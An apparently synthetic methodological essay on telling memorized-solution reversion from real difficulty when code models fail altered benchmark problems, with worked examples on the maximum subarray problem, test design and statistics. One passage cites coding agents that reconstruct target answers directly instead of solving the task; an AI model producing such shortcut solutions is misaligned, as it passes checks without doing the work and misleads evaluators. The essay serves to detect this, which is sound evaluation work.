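# Telling ignored requirement changes from genuine difficulty when code models fail altered programming problems

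## Why a lower score on an altered problem proves little by itself

Code models are language models that write computer programs from plain-language descriptions. Researchers measure them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with automatic tests. Many benchmarks are on the public web along with their solutions, so a model may have seen a problem and its answer during training. In that case, a correct program is weak evidence that the model could have worked out the answer itself. Researchers often respond by altering the problem so that the published answer no longer fits, then measuring how far the score falls. Sometimes the score falls because the model recited the old answer, but a model can also fail an altered problem for the ordinary reasons it might fail any new one, so a large fall alone does not prove recitation.

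### What a benchmark item contains

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model reads a statement containing the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do. It does not see the reference solution (a program known to be correct) or the tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The grader runs the model's program on the test inputs and accepts it only if every test passes.

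Chen and colleagues graded programs by their behaviour rather than their text because programs with different text can do the same job. When they scored Codex's programs with BLEU, which measures textual similarity to the reference solution, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

The main score reported is usually pass@1, the probability that a single program from the model passes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n programs per problem (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and averaged 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. A program that fails adds nothing to c, whatever the reason it failed, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting scores on altered problems.

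A requirement edit changes the statement of an original problem so that the correct program has to behave differently. The result, called a variant, has its own reference solution and tests. A meaning-preserving edit changes only wording or form, so the old reference solution stays correct. The drop is the score on the originals minus the score on their variants. Problems the model solved only in the original form raise the drop, and problems it solved only in the altered form lower it. A reversion is an answer to a variant that is correct for the original problem instead, and the reversion share is the fraction of failures on variants that are reversions.

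### One problem and two edits

The maximum subarray problem shows how much a drop can hide. Given a list of numbers, the program must return the largest sum of any non-empty run of neighbouring elements. For [−2, 1, −3, 4, −1, 2, 1, −5, 4] the answer is 6, from the run 4, −1, 2, 1. The standard solution, Kadane's algorithm, starts two variables at the first element and then reads the rest of the list once, doing this for each element x:

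```
current = max(x, current + x)
best = max(best, current)
```

The first line is the recurrence. The best run ending at x either begins at x or extends the best run ending one place earlier.

Edit A asks for the smallest sum. The solution changes only in that both calls to `max` become `min`, so this is a same-method edit, meaning the original method still works with a small adjustment.

Edit B asks for the largest sum of a run with at least two elements. Beginning at x is no longer allowed, so the recurrence itself has to change. A run of two or more elements that ends at x contains either just x and its predecessor or a longer stretch, which gives

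```
current = x + max(previous, current)
```

where `previous` is the element before x, and both `current` and `best` start as the sum of the first two elements. This is a harder-method edit, if a mild one, since a single pass still does the job.

Suppose one model answers Edit B with Kadane's algorithm, unchanged. Another model tries to meet the new requirement by keeping Kadane's recurrence, counting the length of the current run, and updating `best` only when that length is at least two. The second answer looks sensible but is wrong, because Kadane's recurrence discards a predecessor that would lower the sum, and the two-element minimum sometimes requires keeping it.

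| List | Kadane's algorithm, unchanged | Kadane's algorithm with a length counter | Correct answer for Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, −1, 2] | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| [5, −9, 3, 1] | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| [−1, 5, −3] | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Both programs fail on the last list and score zero, but only the unchanged one is a reversion. Running both on the original problem's tests would tell them apart. The lists in the lower two rows are discriminating inputs, meaning that the old and new reference solutions give different outputs on them. If the variant's tests held only lists like [4, −1, 2], both wrong programs would pass and the score would not drop.

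### Four explanations of a drop

A drop in score can come from reversion to the original requirements, greater difficulty, a faulty or ambiguous variant, or a general sensitivity to wording. All four can contribute to the same drop.

Reversion is plausible for a problem this famous. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reprints an item from a training corpus that poses the maximum subarray problem and solves it with Kadane's algorithm, and pairs it with a related problem in MBPP, another Python benchmark, about the surplus of zeros over ones in a binary string. But a model that has learned Kadane's algorithm also has a head start on Edit A. It may even have seen Edit A itself, because the appendix of *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) reprints a HumanEval problem that asks for exactly this minimum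 sum.

A change that makes a problem harder can lower a model's score even if the model isn't recalling the original solution. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025), which tested a range of models on 100 unmodified LeetCode-style problems, average accuracy fell from 77.6% on the easy problems to 38.3% on the hard ones. A requirement edit that moved a problem from the easy group to the hard group could therefore lower accuracy by about 39 points without any model reverting to the original answer. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark with graded difficulty levels, shows the same pattern for every model tested, and the strongest model overall, gpt-4.1-mini, reaches a pass@1 of only 0.20 at the top level. Few requirement edits make a problem that much harder, but the drops under discussion are often only about ten points, which a smaller increase in difficulty could explain.

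A model can also fail because the altered problem is ambiguous. "The smallest sum of a contiguous subarray" leaves open whether the subarray may be empty. For [3, 1, 2], the answer is 0 if it may be and 1 if it may not. The University of Toronto's *minimum sum segment* exercise treats the two readings as separate questions. For the maximum, *Approximate Maintenance of Maximum Subarray Sum in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) calls the non-empty version "more standard" and notes that the empty version's answer is the larger of zero and the non-empty answer, so the two differ only when every number is negative. If the problem statement leaves this open and the tests assume one reading, a competent program that uses the other will fail.

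Reference solutions can be wrong too. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, built a benchmark of a thousand data-science problems from questions on the programming forum StackOverflow. One question asked for the column whose name contains a given string "but does not exactly match it". The top-voted human answer ignored that condition, and the team had to correct the program before using it as a reference. (Overlooking a stated requirement is evidently not peculiar to machines.)

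Rewording a problem can change a model's score even when the task stays the same. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* also presented its problems in other forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.0% on the originals, 5.2 points lower when the problems were moved to a different domain, and 2.4 points higher when they were written as stories. Changing a requirement always changes some of the wording too, so the new wording may cause part of any drop. A difference of a few points in either direction is hard to distinguish from no effect.

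### How researchers first read the drops

In 2022 there was strong reason to suspect memorization. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022) gave Codex 115 Python problems from the competitive programming site HackerRank, and it solved 111 at the first attempt. Without the input and output specifications, Codex still produced programs in the format HackerRank expected for 84 of 100 problems. Given only the first sentence of the problem statement, which did not describe the task, it produced the complete HackerRank solution for 33 of 88. These results are hard to explain unless Codex had memorized the original problems.

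Karmakar and colleagues then changed the requirements of 20 problems, choosing ones for which a different objective was easy to define. They expected a high success rate, but Codex solved three. In one variant, the program had to print the product of a set's elements instead of the sum, and Codex reverted to the program for the sum. They write that Codex was "often" producing the original's solution in the 17 failures, but they give no count, so the share of reversions is unknown. Their tests with missing information show that Codex had memorized many of the original problems, but not that this memory caused any particular failure on a variant.

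The same paper proposed a more systematic design. The researcher marks mutation points in a problem statement, which are places where one word or value can replace another, and generates every combination. Problems had up to eight mutation points, and a single problem yielded as many as 250 variants. Writing tests by hand for each variant would be impractical, so a correct reference program, called the oracle, produces the expected outputs for a fixed set of inputs. The success rates for each value at each mutation point then show which values lead to more failures.

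One of these problems, from HumanEval, asked for the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ. Codex solved it but failed when the statement asked for NAND, XNOR or XAND instead. Of all the examples Karmakar and colleagues give, this is probably the weakest evidence that the model reverted to the original problem. They do not describe the wrong programs. The outputs alone would have been strong evidence for or against reversion, because a leftover XOR program agrees with NAND on three of the four possible pairs of bits and disagrees with XNOR on all four. XAND has no firmly established meaning (the paper treats it as another name for XNOR), so Codex may have failed that version because the statement was ambiguous. Karmakar and colleagues also consider HumanEval less prone to memorization, because OpenAI kept it out of Codex's training data.

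Another of their tests suggests that wording can affect the result. In variants of Fizz Buzz, an interview exercise about divisibility, Codex sometimes treated "twenty-three" as 23 and sometimes as two minus three, even though the requirement was the same.

Lai and colleagues distinguished more finely between kinds of edits. Surface edits preserve the problem's meaning. Semantic edits change a requirement but are meant to keep the difficulty the same. For example, the edited problem might ask for the minimum instead of the maximum. Difficult rewrites are meant to make the problem harder. The work was slow, because even swapping minimum and maximum meant finding every mention in the statement and then updating the code context, the reference solution and the evaluation. They also required the evaluation to reject programs they knew to be wrong, including solutions to other versions of the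 same problem. This guards against tests too weak to detect that a program ignored the edit.

Lai and colleagues began with a pilot on 20 problems from numpy-100, a set of exercises that people have copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex-002, a later version of Codex, scored 72.5% on the originals, 50.8% after surface edits and 23.6% after semantic edits. After semantic edits, it still gave the original problem's answer in 36% of cases. They concluded that the model was solving the originals from memory.

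The 36% is direct evidence of reversion, and much better evidence than the drop alone. Reversions made up about 47% of the failures (36 out of 76.4) if the figure counts all answers to the semantic variants, or 36% if it counts only failures. Either way, more than half of the wrong answers were wrong in some other way. Rewording alone had already lowered the score by 21.7 points, which could reflect brittle memory of the original text or sensitivity to phrasing.

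On DS-1000 proper the effects shrank. Lai and colleagues compared each kind of edit with the originals it came from:

| Kind of edit | Codex-002 on the originals | On the edited problems | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 53.2% | 49.8% | 3.4 |
| Semantic | 47.2% | 38.2% | 9.0 |
| Difficult rewrite | 46.8% | 21.0% | 25.8 |

They took the smaller drops as an indirect sign that Codex-002 might have memorized some StackOverflow solutions, though with less effect because fewer copies of them exist online. That may be right, but the three rows use different sets of original problems, so subtracting 3.4 from 9.0 does not isolate the effect of the changed requirement. The average also combines very different drops, from 3.6 points on 88 semantic variants for Pandas to 34.6 points on only 11 for PyTorch.

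The bottom row shows by far the largest drop, 25.8 points, and nobody reads it as memorization, because the annotators made those problems harder on purpose. They separated these problems from the semantic row using their opinion of what is harder for people, and the difference can be small. One difficult rewrite, for example, replaces "highest" with "lowest" and also changes the shape of the output. If some semantic edits were harder than they looked, part of the 9.0-point drop in that row is also due to added difficulty. Measuring how much would require a separate control for difficulty.

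### Inferring memorization from sensitivity

The practice of inferring memorization from a drop in score has since become a formal method. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 datasets, using only edits that preserved meaning. For problems stated in words, they produced five paraphrases, ordered by distance from the original. For tasks that start from code, they renamed progressively more variables. They defined a problem's sensitivity as the largest drop in performance between consecutive levels of alteration.

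Djiré and colleagues base their inference on what they call the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis, which holds that small changes make a model's performance collapse abruptly on memorized material but decline gradually on material it has understood. The most striking result was StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a large set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most of the code-generation benchmarks. They read this as potential memorization, and their description of StarCoder's training data lists APPS. But it also lists the contest collection CodeContest, where they report no comparable rise.

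Inferring memorization from high sensitivity requires assuming that nothing else causes an abrupt fall in performance. Djiré and colleagues do not quite assume this, since they allow that high sensitivity may instead reflect "knowledge gaps", meaning that the model never learned enough to handle the altered input. When all the models showed higher sensitivity on writing tests than on writing programs, the researchers attributed it to the harder task. The same measurement is therefore treated as a sign of memorization in one case and of difficulty in another, and choosing between them depends on background knowledge about the model and the task.

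Low sensitivity doesn't reliably show real understanding either. Models showed unexpectedly low sensitivity on Defects4J (bugs from Java projects) and CVEFixes (patches for security flaws), two datasets that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. The models may generalize well on these datasets. Djiré and colleagues also suggest that a model that has seen an item very many times may tolerate noise around it even if it has only memorized the item.

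They left meaning-changing edits to future work. That gap is the important one for studying reversion, because the old program is still correct after a meaning-preserving edit. A model that recognizes the maximum subarray problem under any paraphrase and writes Kadane's algorithm from memory will pass every time and look robust. Relying on memory this way fails only when the requirement changes, as in Edit B.

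## Writing altered problems that separate the two explanations

A variant can help to separate reversion from difficulty only if a program written for the original problem fails it, and fails by returning the old answer rather than by crashing. The statement must also be clear enough for a competent programmer to solve. Making the edit is quick, and most of the work goes into checking these conditions. In order, the researcher should:

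1. Choose an edit whose effect on the correct program is predictable.
2. Write the new reference solution.
3. Keep the function's signature (its name, arguments and return type) and the input format, so that the old tests still run.
4. Generate discriminating inputs.
5. Run both reference solutions on both sets of tests. Each should pass its own and fail the other's.
6. Ask a second person to solve the variant from its text alone.

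### Choosing the edit and writing its solution

An edit is predictable when the researcher can name in advance what should change and what should stay the same. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) gives an example from outside benchmark construction. Fourteen models wrote a DNS resolver, the program that looks up internet addresses, from a security specification. The researchers then added a paragraph requiring the resolver to randomize the letter case of each name it sent and to drop any reply that didn't match exactly. They predicted that this would remove one weakness but not change the rate of a second, which the specification already covered. The first weakness fell from 42 of 42 programs to 13 of 38, while the second, which served as the control, stayed at 24%. Without the control, a general improvement in the programs could have explained the drop.

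Replacing one named operation with another usually has a predictable effect. In a problem that Karmakar and colleagues used, the program encodes a string with a hash function, and the edit changes the function, for instance from MD5 to SHA1. The two functions produce codes of different lengths, so the correct output changes on every input. Templates, however, can produce contradictory requirements. Another of their problems asks the program to double every character of one class and triple every character of another, with a slot for each class. If both slots contain "letter", the program would have to both double and triple each letter, so anyone who generates every combination has to remove such cases.

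A researcher can alter a problem by editing either its statement or its program first. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with the program. They had GPT-5 change one core element of the reference solution and then write a matching description, for all 378 problems in MBPP+ (a version of MBPP with more tests) and all 1,140 in BigCodeBench, a harder Python benchmark. This order ensures that each variant has a program to run, but the new description may leave out what the program does in unusual cases.

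The new reference solution needs an independent check. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) compared each new reference in *AlgoBench*, a set of variants of competitive-programming problems, with a brute-force solution on at least 1,000 small random inputs. For the subarray problem, a brute-force solution tries every start and end, adds up the elements between them and keeps the best total. For Edit B (the largest sum of a run of two or more elements), it only has to skip runs of one element. Because this program doesn't use Kadane's recurrence, it would expose the faulty length-counter solution on a list such as [−1, 5, −3].

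Variants written by a language model especially need execution checks, because a model can write the wrong expected outputs. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) had a model alter test code from real Python projects, but ran the altered code to obtain the expected values. They kept a test only if it ran without errors, its new assertions passed, and it called the project's functions in the same order as before.

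Running a program shows what it returns, which may not be what the problem statement asks for. *RePro* (2026) describes three kinds of failure in VarBench, which generates variants of mathematics problems along with executable solutions. Running the code reliably catches only the first kind, solutions that crash. The other two are solutions that run but give wrong answers, and problems that break a constraint the text only implies.

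### Keeping the interface fixed

If the input format changes, the old program may fail only because it can't read the input. One AlgoBench example starts from a problem about sums over ranges of a fixed list. The variant adds operations that update the list, asks for the maximum over a range instead of the sum, and begins each line of input with a code for the type of operation. The old solution fails, but its failure doesn't show what a model that reverted to the original problem would have answered.

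AlgoBench also counts an old solution as failing if it runs out of time or memory. For 240 of the 1,212 candidate variants, the edit raised the limit on input size. This tests whether a model can find a faster algorithm, but the correct outputs don't change, so no input distinguishes the old and new solutions by their answers.

Function names matter too. Zhang and colleagues renamed `decimal_to_binary` to `decimal_to_binary_rev` in a variant that returns the binary digits in reverse order. The new name gives the model a hint, and a program that keeps the old name will crash when the tests call the new one. But keeping the old name is misleading if, for example, a function called `max_subarray` must return a minimum. Using the same neutral name in the original and the variant avoids both problems.

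Some old inputs may become invalid even when the signature stays the same. The list [7] is valid for the original subarray problem, but it contains no run of two elements, so the reference solution for Edit B would crash on it. The variant's statement should specify that the list has at least two elements, and its tests should exclude [7].

### Finding inputs that expose the old program

The reference solutions for the subarray problem give these outputs (Edit A asks for the smallest sum):

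| Input | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, −10, 3, 1] | 5 | −10 | 4 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| [5, −1, 4] | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| [−4, −2, −7] | −2 | −13 | −6 |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | no answer |

The top row distinguishes all three problems. Almost any list works for Edit A, because the largest and smallest sums are equal only when the list has one element or is all zeros.

Edit B is harder to test. On [1, 2, 3] the best run already has three elements, so the minimum length makes no difference. The two answers differ only when every best run is a single element. For that to happen, the largest element must have only negative neighbours, because extending the run to a zero or positive neighbour would not lower the sum. Even then the answers can be the same, as with [5, −1, 4], where the best run is the whole list. A generator that draws only positive numbers would never produce an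 input that separates the two answers for Edit B.

The simplest method is to generate many varied inputs, run both reference solutions, and keep plenty of inputs on which the outputs differ. If the two solutions agree on 90% of random inputs, eight random tests have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of including none that distinguishes them, and it takes 44 tests to bring that chance below 1%. Some inputs on which the solutions agree are also useful as controls. For example, if both return 6 on [1, 2, 3], a program that returns something else has an error that the new requirement can't explain.

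Reusing the original problem's inputs is convenient, but some inputs can give the same output before and after the change. Zhang and colleagues reused the inputs for MBPP+ and recomputed the expected outputs with the new reference solutions. In the reversed-binary variant, the input 8 distinguishes the two versions because "1000" becomes "0001", but 5, 7 and 9 do not because their binary forms read the same in both directions. Another variant makes a string comparison ignore capital letters. The example in the original problem statement compares "blue" with four other colours, and the answer is False in both versions.

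*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) also reused old tests for 100 subtle variants of HumanEval problems, with an average of 745 tests per problem. One variant counts only lowercase vowels, where the original counted all vowels. Its tests can detect a model solving the original problem instead only if some of the test strings contain capital vowels.

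Running both reference solutions on both sets of tests catches these problems. The old solution should fail the variant's tests by returning wrong values, since an exception may only mean that the interface changed. The researcher can also run deliberately wrong programs. *VeriContest* (2026) had a language model write subtly broken versions of a correct solution with the same function signatures, and kept those that passed some but not all of the tests. The length-counter program would suit Edit B. An empty function is an even simpler check. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tried functions that did no real work on 191 Python problems from an existing benchmark, and one of those functions passed.

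Variants that return numbers or lists are much easier to interpret than variants that return Booleans. On a discriminating input, the old and new programs return opposite Boolean values, so any wrong Boolean answer matches the old one, and a model that completely misunderstood the variant could look as if it had reverted. Testing several inputs helps, since random guesses would match the old answers on all of ten discriminating inputs only about once in a thousand tries. But wrong programs don't guess at random, so they could match more often than that.

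### Making the statement clear without giving the edit away

The person who solves the variant should not have seen either reference solution. If their program fails the tests, either they made a mistake or the statement doesn't match the tests, and it is usually easy to find out which. Zhang and colleagues had four programmers review every variant, but the reviewers judged each statement alongside its solution. That is a weaker check because the code shows what an unclear sentence was supposed to mean.

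Xia and colleagues automated part of this process. GPT-4 wrote each variant and solved it, and that solution's outputs on the test inputs became the expected outputs. GPT-4 then added or corrected examples in the statement and solved the problem again. If the two solutions disagreed on the test inputs, GPT-4 rewrote the statement and the process started over. The researchers also examined every problem by hand, which was useful because two solutions from one model can share a misreading. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) makes the same point in its title. That study uses deliberately ambiguous and contradictory benchmark problems.

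Spelling out edge cases helps models write correct code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 participants write and revise Python programs with a language model. When participants had to specify constraints, edge cases, tie-breaking rules and error handling, failures on hidden tests fell by 47.2%. Lightly structuring the specification reduced them by only 8.7%. For Edit A, the statement should at least say that the run can't be empty.

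For a test to be fair, the problem statement must also determine the correct output for each discriminating input. According to *TestJack* (2026), an earlier tool, PatchDiff, compared how models' bug fixes and the reference fixes behaved. Reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing fixes they examined as incorrect.

How visible to make the edit is a matter of judgement. Changing one word of a familiar statement is most likely to make the model revert to the original problem's solution, but it also tests attention, since anyone can overlook one word. A more prominent edit is fairer because failing it is harder to excuse as a slip, but it is less likely to cause reversion. Few reversions on prominent edits therefore don't show that a model would rarely revert on subtle ones.

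The examples in the problem statement also affect this. The usual example for the maximum subarray problem, [−2, 1, −3, 4, −1, 2, 1, −5, 4], has the answer 6 under both the original and Edit B, so keeping it is accurate but doesn't help the reader notice the change. Under Edit A the answer becomes −5, and a leftover 6 would contradict the new requirement. A reasonable compromise is to state the requirement once, in the main sentence, and include one example whose answer differs between the original and altered problems.

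### What faulty variants do to the results

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 sound variants, reverts on 20 and makes other mistakes on the remaining 20. Now suppose ten of the variants are faulty, the faults are spread evenly across the model's answers, and the researchers recognize every reversion among the failures, including those in programs that crash.

| Fault in ten variants | Score | Reversion share |
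|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| The tests accept the old program | 62% | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| An interface change makes every program crash | 54% | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| Ambiguous wording leads half of the otherwise correct programs to another reading | 57% | 20 of 43 (47%) |
| The same, but the other reading matches the original problem | 57% | 23 of 43 (53%) |

When the tests accept the old program, reverting to it counts as a success, and the drop in score looks too small. AlgoBench has a similar case. One variant of the knapsack problem, which is about choosing items with the greatest total value within a limit, requires dynamic programming instead of a simple rule that picks items by their ratio of value to weight. Every sampled program used the simple rule and still passed the functional tests, so the score was 100% even though none of them really solved the problem.

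An interface fault shows up as error messages instead of wrong values, usually from strong and weak models alike. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) found related faults in quantum programming benchmarks, including tests that never ran and valid programs blocked by imports that the reference solution needed. If every model scores zero on a variant, the researcher should first suspect a fault in the variant.

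When an altered problem is ambiguous, for example about whether Edit A allows an empty run, several models tend to give the same unexpected answer. Ambiguity does more damage when one reading restores the original behaviour. If the vowel problem asked for "the number of vowels in the lowercase string", a sensible programmer might convert the string to lowercase and then count, which gives the original answer. The program would pass the original's tests and look like a reversion, even though the programmer had tried to follow the new sentence.

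### How often audits find faults

The most useful published figures for requirement edits come from AlgoBench, because Song and colleagues ran the old solutions on the altered problems. They rejected 347 of their 1,212 candidates (29%) because the old solution still passed. Among edits that changed the objective, which are the closest to Edit A, they rejected 52 of 192 (27%) for this reason. They removed another 139 candidates by checking the new reference solutions against brute force. Two more checks, on similarity to the original and on the efficiency of the new solution, left 598 variants, slightly under half of the candidates.

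Song and colleagues also tried leaving out one check at a time. When they skipped the test of the old solution, that solution still passed on 38.7% of the variants that got through the other checks. When they skipped the brute-force comparison, 16.8% of the variants had an invalid reference solution. Even with every check in place, they report that the old solution passed on 3.2%, which is odd, since the check should have removed those variants. A language model drafted the variants under fairly ambitious editing rules, so a careful person making small edits would probably produce fewer flawed variants.

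In the human review by Zhang and colleagues, four programmers accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ variants and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench variants at the first pass, and rejected variants went back for rewriting. The programmers judged whether the statement matched the solution and whether the difficulty was similar, so they would not have noticed if the old program also passed the tests for a clear, correct variant. None of the three validation checks that Zhang and colleagues describe runs the old solution on the new tests, so the high acceptance rate is compatible with AlgoBench's 38.7%.

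Other audits by reading vary widely in their results. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert found that five of 30 edits to a software specification introduced incorrect claims. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) used a model to judge whether edited programming problems followed the instructions for each edit. For example, when the instruction was to remove a requirement, the model had to confirm that exactly one requirement was gone and nothing else had changed. Three researchers who examined a sample of 100 agreed with 97% of these judgements. In mathematics, *Code2Math* (2026) reports that human reviewers confirmed 126 of 127 altered problems that GPT-5.2 had already judged valid. This is a good result for the filter, but it gives little information about how many problems were faulty before filtering.

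Even unaltered benchmarks often have weak tests, which makes reusing those tests for variants riskier. *Probe to Generate* (2026) made altered versions of the reference fixes in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. For 385 of 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered program still passed all the tests.

*CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark with an unusually detailed audit, rated the tests of 111 of 138 tasks as needing revision or rejection. For 59 tasks, the reviewer showed that an incorrect solution passed the tests. For 28, the tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention, and for 7, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests.

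The CodeAssay team then regraded 1,890 programs with the repaired tests, and the verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%). The overall score moved by only about 0.2 points, because 83 programs went from passing to failing and 87 from failing to passing. A benchmark can therefore have a nearly correct average while many individual verdicts are wrong. Those wrong verdicts matter in a study of reversion because the reversion share depends on which programs failed and why.

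## Running failing programs against the original tests

When a model's program fails a variant, the quickest way to find out whether the model reverted to the original problem is to run the program on that problem's tests. If it passes, the model has written a working program for the original problem. Karmakar and colleagues could have used this check to replace their "often" with a number, and anyone who has built a variant properly already has everything needed to run it.

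The researcher runs every program the model wrote for the variants, including the ones that passed. The inputs come from both test suites, leaving out any that the variant's statement rules out, such as [7] for Edit B (the largest sum of a run of at least two elements). Each input gets two expected outputs, one from each reference solution:

```
passes_new = all(program(x) == new_reference(x) for x in inputs)
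passes_old = all(program(x) == old_reference(x) for x in discriminating)
```

The second line uses only the discriminating inputs. There must be at least one, because Python's `all` returns True for an empty list, so the check would count every failure on a variant without any as a reversion. If the variant's function has a new name, the testing script should accept the old name too.

In an invented example, a model solves 160 original problems and 100 of their altered versions. Of the 60 programs that fail, 36 pass the original tests.

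| | Passes the old tests | Fails the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the variant's tests** | 0 (should be empty) | 100 (solved) |
| **Fails the variant's tests** | 36 (reversions) | 24 (other failures) |

Of the 60 failures, 36 (60%) are reversions. The model solved all 160 original problems, so its score falls from 100% to 62.5% on the altered ones, a drop of 37.5 percentage points. Reversions account for 22.5 of those points (36 of 160) and other failures for 15 (24 of 160).

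The top-left cell should be empty because a deterministic program can't give two different answers to the same input. If a program does appear there, either the variant has no inputs that require a different answer from the original, or the program's output changes from run to run.

The 24 other failures are worth sorting into crashes, timeouts and wrong values, because a crash may come from unfinished code or a change of interface, while a wrong value is more likely to reflect how the model understood the task. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), which tested models on deliberately hardened problems, used a grader that recorded crashes as wrong answers for one group of problems. When the researchers reran 300 of these "wrong answers", 170 (56.7%) were crashes, 128 were genuine wrong answers and two were slow runs. Some of the genuine wrong answers came from reading "exactly one"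 as "at least one".

### How precise the share is

With only 60 failures, the 60% is a rough estimate. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 47% to 71%. For a share p among n failures, the limits of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. If none of ten failures is a reversion, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the model never reverts. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 28%.

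Karmakar and colleagues had 17 failures, so even an exact count of reversions would have left the share very uncertain. If they had counted nine, a bare majority, the 95% confidence interval would have been 31% to 74%.

Both formulas assume that failures are independent, but failures on variants of the same original are not. The 250 variants that Karmakar and colleagues made from a single problem mostly provide information about that problem. The usual remedy is to resample whole originals. The researcher draws 160 originals at random with replacement, keeps every variant and program from each, recomputes the share, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the recomputed shares.

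The reversion share should also appear next to the reversion rate, which is reversions divided by all variants (22.5% in the example). A better model might fail only 15 of the 160 variants, 12 of them by reverting. Its reversion share would be higher, at 80%, although it reverts a third as often. The share is a fraction of failures, so it can rise just because a model makes fewer failures of other kinds.

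### Passing the old tests by accident

The length-counter program for Edit B is an attempt at the new requirement, so it isn't a reversion. But if the original's test suite contains only lists like [4, −1, 2], the program passes every test, and a researcher who ran the published tests unchanged would count it as a reversion. Adding a single input on which the program's output differs from the original problem's correct answer, such as [5, −9, 3, 1], is enough to show that it isn't one.

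This is why only discriminating inputs should be used to decide whether a program has reverted. A program that gives the old answer on all of them but fails some of the other inputs has still reverted, and it also has a second fault.

Published tests sometimes accept wrong programs. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) describes a manual search that found 19 incorrect programs among those that had passed HumanEval's tests, including one from GPT-3.5 that mishandled an input of 0. HumanEval+, an extended version of the benchmark, adds about 764 tests per problem, which substantially reduces such false passes according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an automated judge found a bug in a submission that had passed the official tests of USACO, an American programming contest. The program marked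 unset entries with a value that could also be legitimate data.

Near misses like these do little harm to the check. GPT-3.5's program was clearly an attempt at the problem it had been given, so if the same program had been the answer to a variant, calling it a reversion would have been correct despite the zero bug. The check fails when a program attempts the new requirement, gets it wrong, and happens to return the old answers.

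A decoy gives a rough idea of how often failing programs pass the original tests by accident. The decoy is another variant of the original problem, one the model never saw, and the researcher runs the failing programs on its tests. Any program that passes does so by accident. The decoy has to resemble the variant the programs failed about as closely as the original does. For programs that failed Edit B, a suitable decoy might ask for the largest sum of a run of at least three elements. Edit A, which asks for the smallest sum, would be a poor choice because almost no wrong answer to Edit B would match it.

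Trying the check on programs whose origin is already known is better still. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) offers a good model from scientific computing. It ran each program on a changed problem to determine whether the program solved an equation numerically or reconstructed the target answer directly. The paper validated this test on 35 programs of known type. The test identified all 15 direct reconstructions. Of the 20 numerical programs, 18 followed the changed problem. The other two, which the test classed as relying on special features of the original data, failed the changed problem but recovered their accuracy on new data with the same features.

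The test caught all fifteen programs, which is reassuring, but a Wilson interval shows that it could still miss about 20% of such programs. The same study gives a reason to prefer running programs to reading them. In three of its experiments, both human reviewers had labelled four of 44 programs as using an invalid method, yet all 44 followed the changed problem.

For reversion, the known programs would be correct solutions to the originals, which should all count as reversions, and botched attempts at the variants, which should not. These give two error rates. Let a be the fraction of other failures that the check mistakes for reversions, and m the fraction of real reversions that it misses. Then

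true share = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − m).

In the invented example, with a = 10% and m = 0, the correction lowers the observed 60% to 56%. If the check also misses 15% of real reversions, the estimate rises to 67%. Both estimates fall within the interval of 47% to 71%, so errors of this size matter less than the small sample of 60 failures.

The check can also run in the other direction, by running programs that failed the originals on the tests of the corresponding variants. Suppose the model failed 40 of 200 originals. If two of those 40 programs pass the variant tests, the rate is 5%, against 60% in the first direction, the imbalance expected if the model is falling back on familiar originals. If 20 pass, the model is confusing the two tasks in both directions, perhaps because the wording is unclear or because the variant is as well known as the original (as may be true of the minimum-sum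 problem). Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, made this two-way comparison for a related task, predicting a program's output. The reverse check is a rougher control in code generation, because the originals a model fails tend to be harder than the ones it solves.

### Selecting the originals

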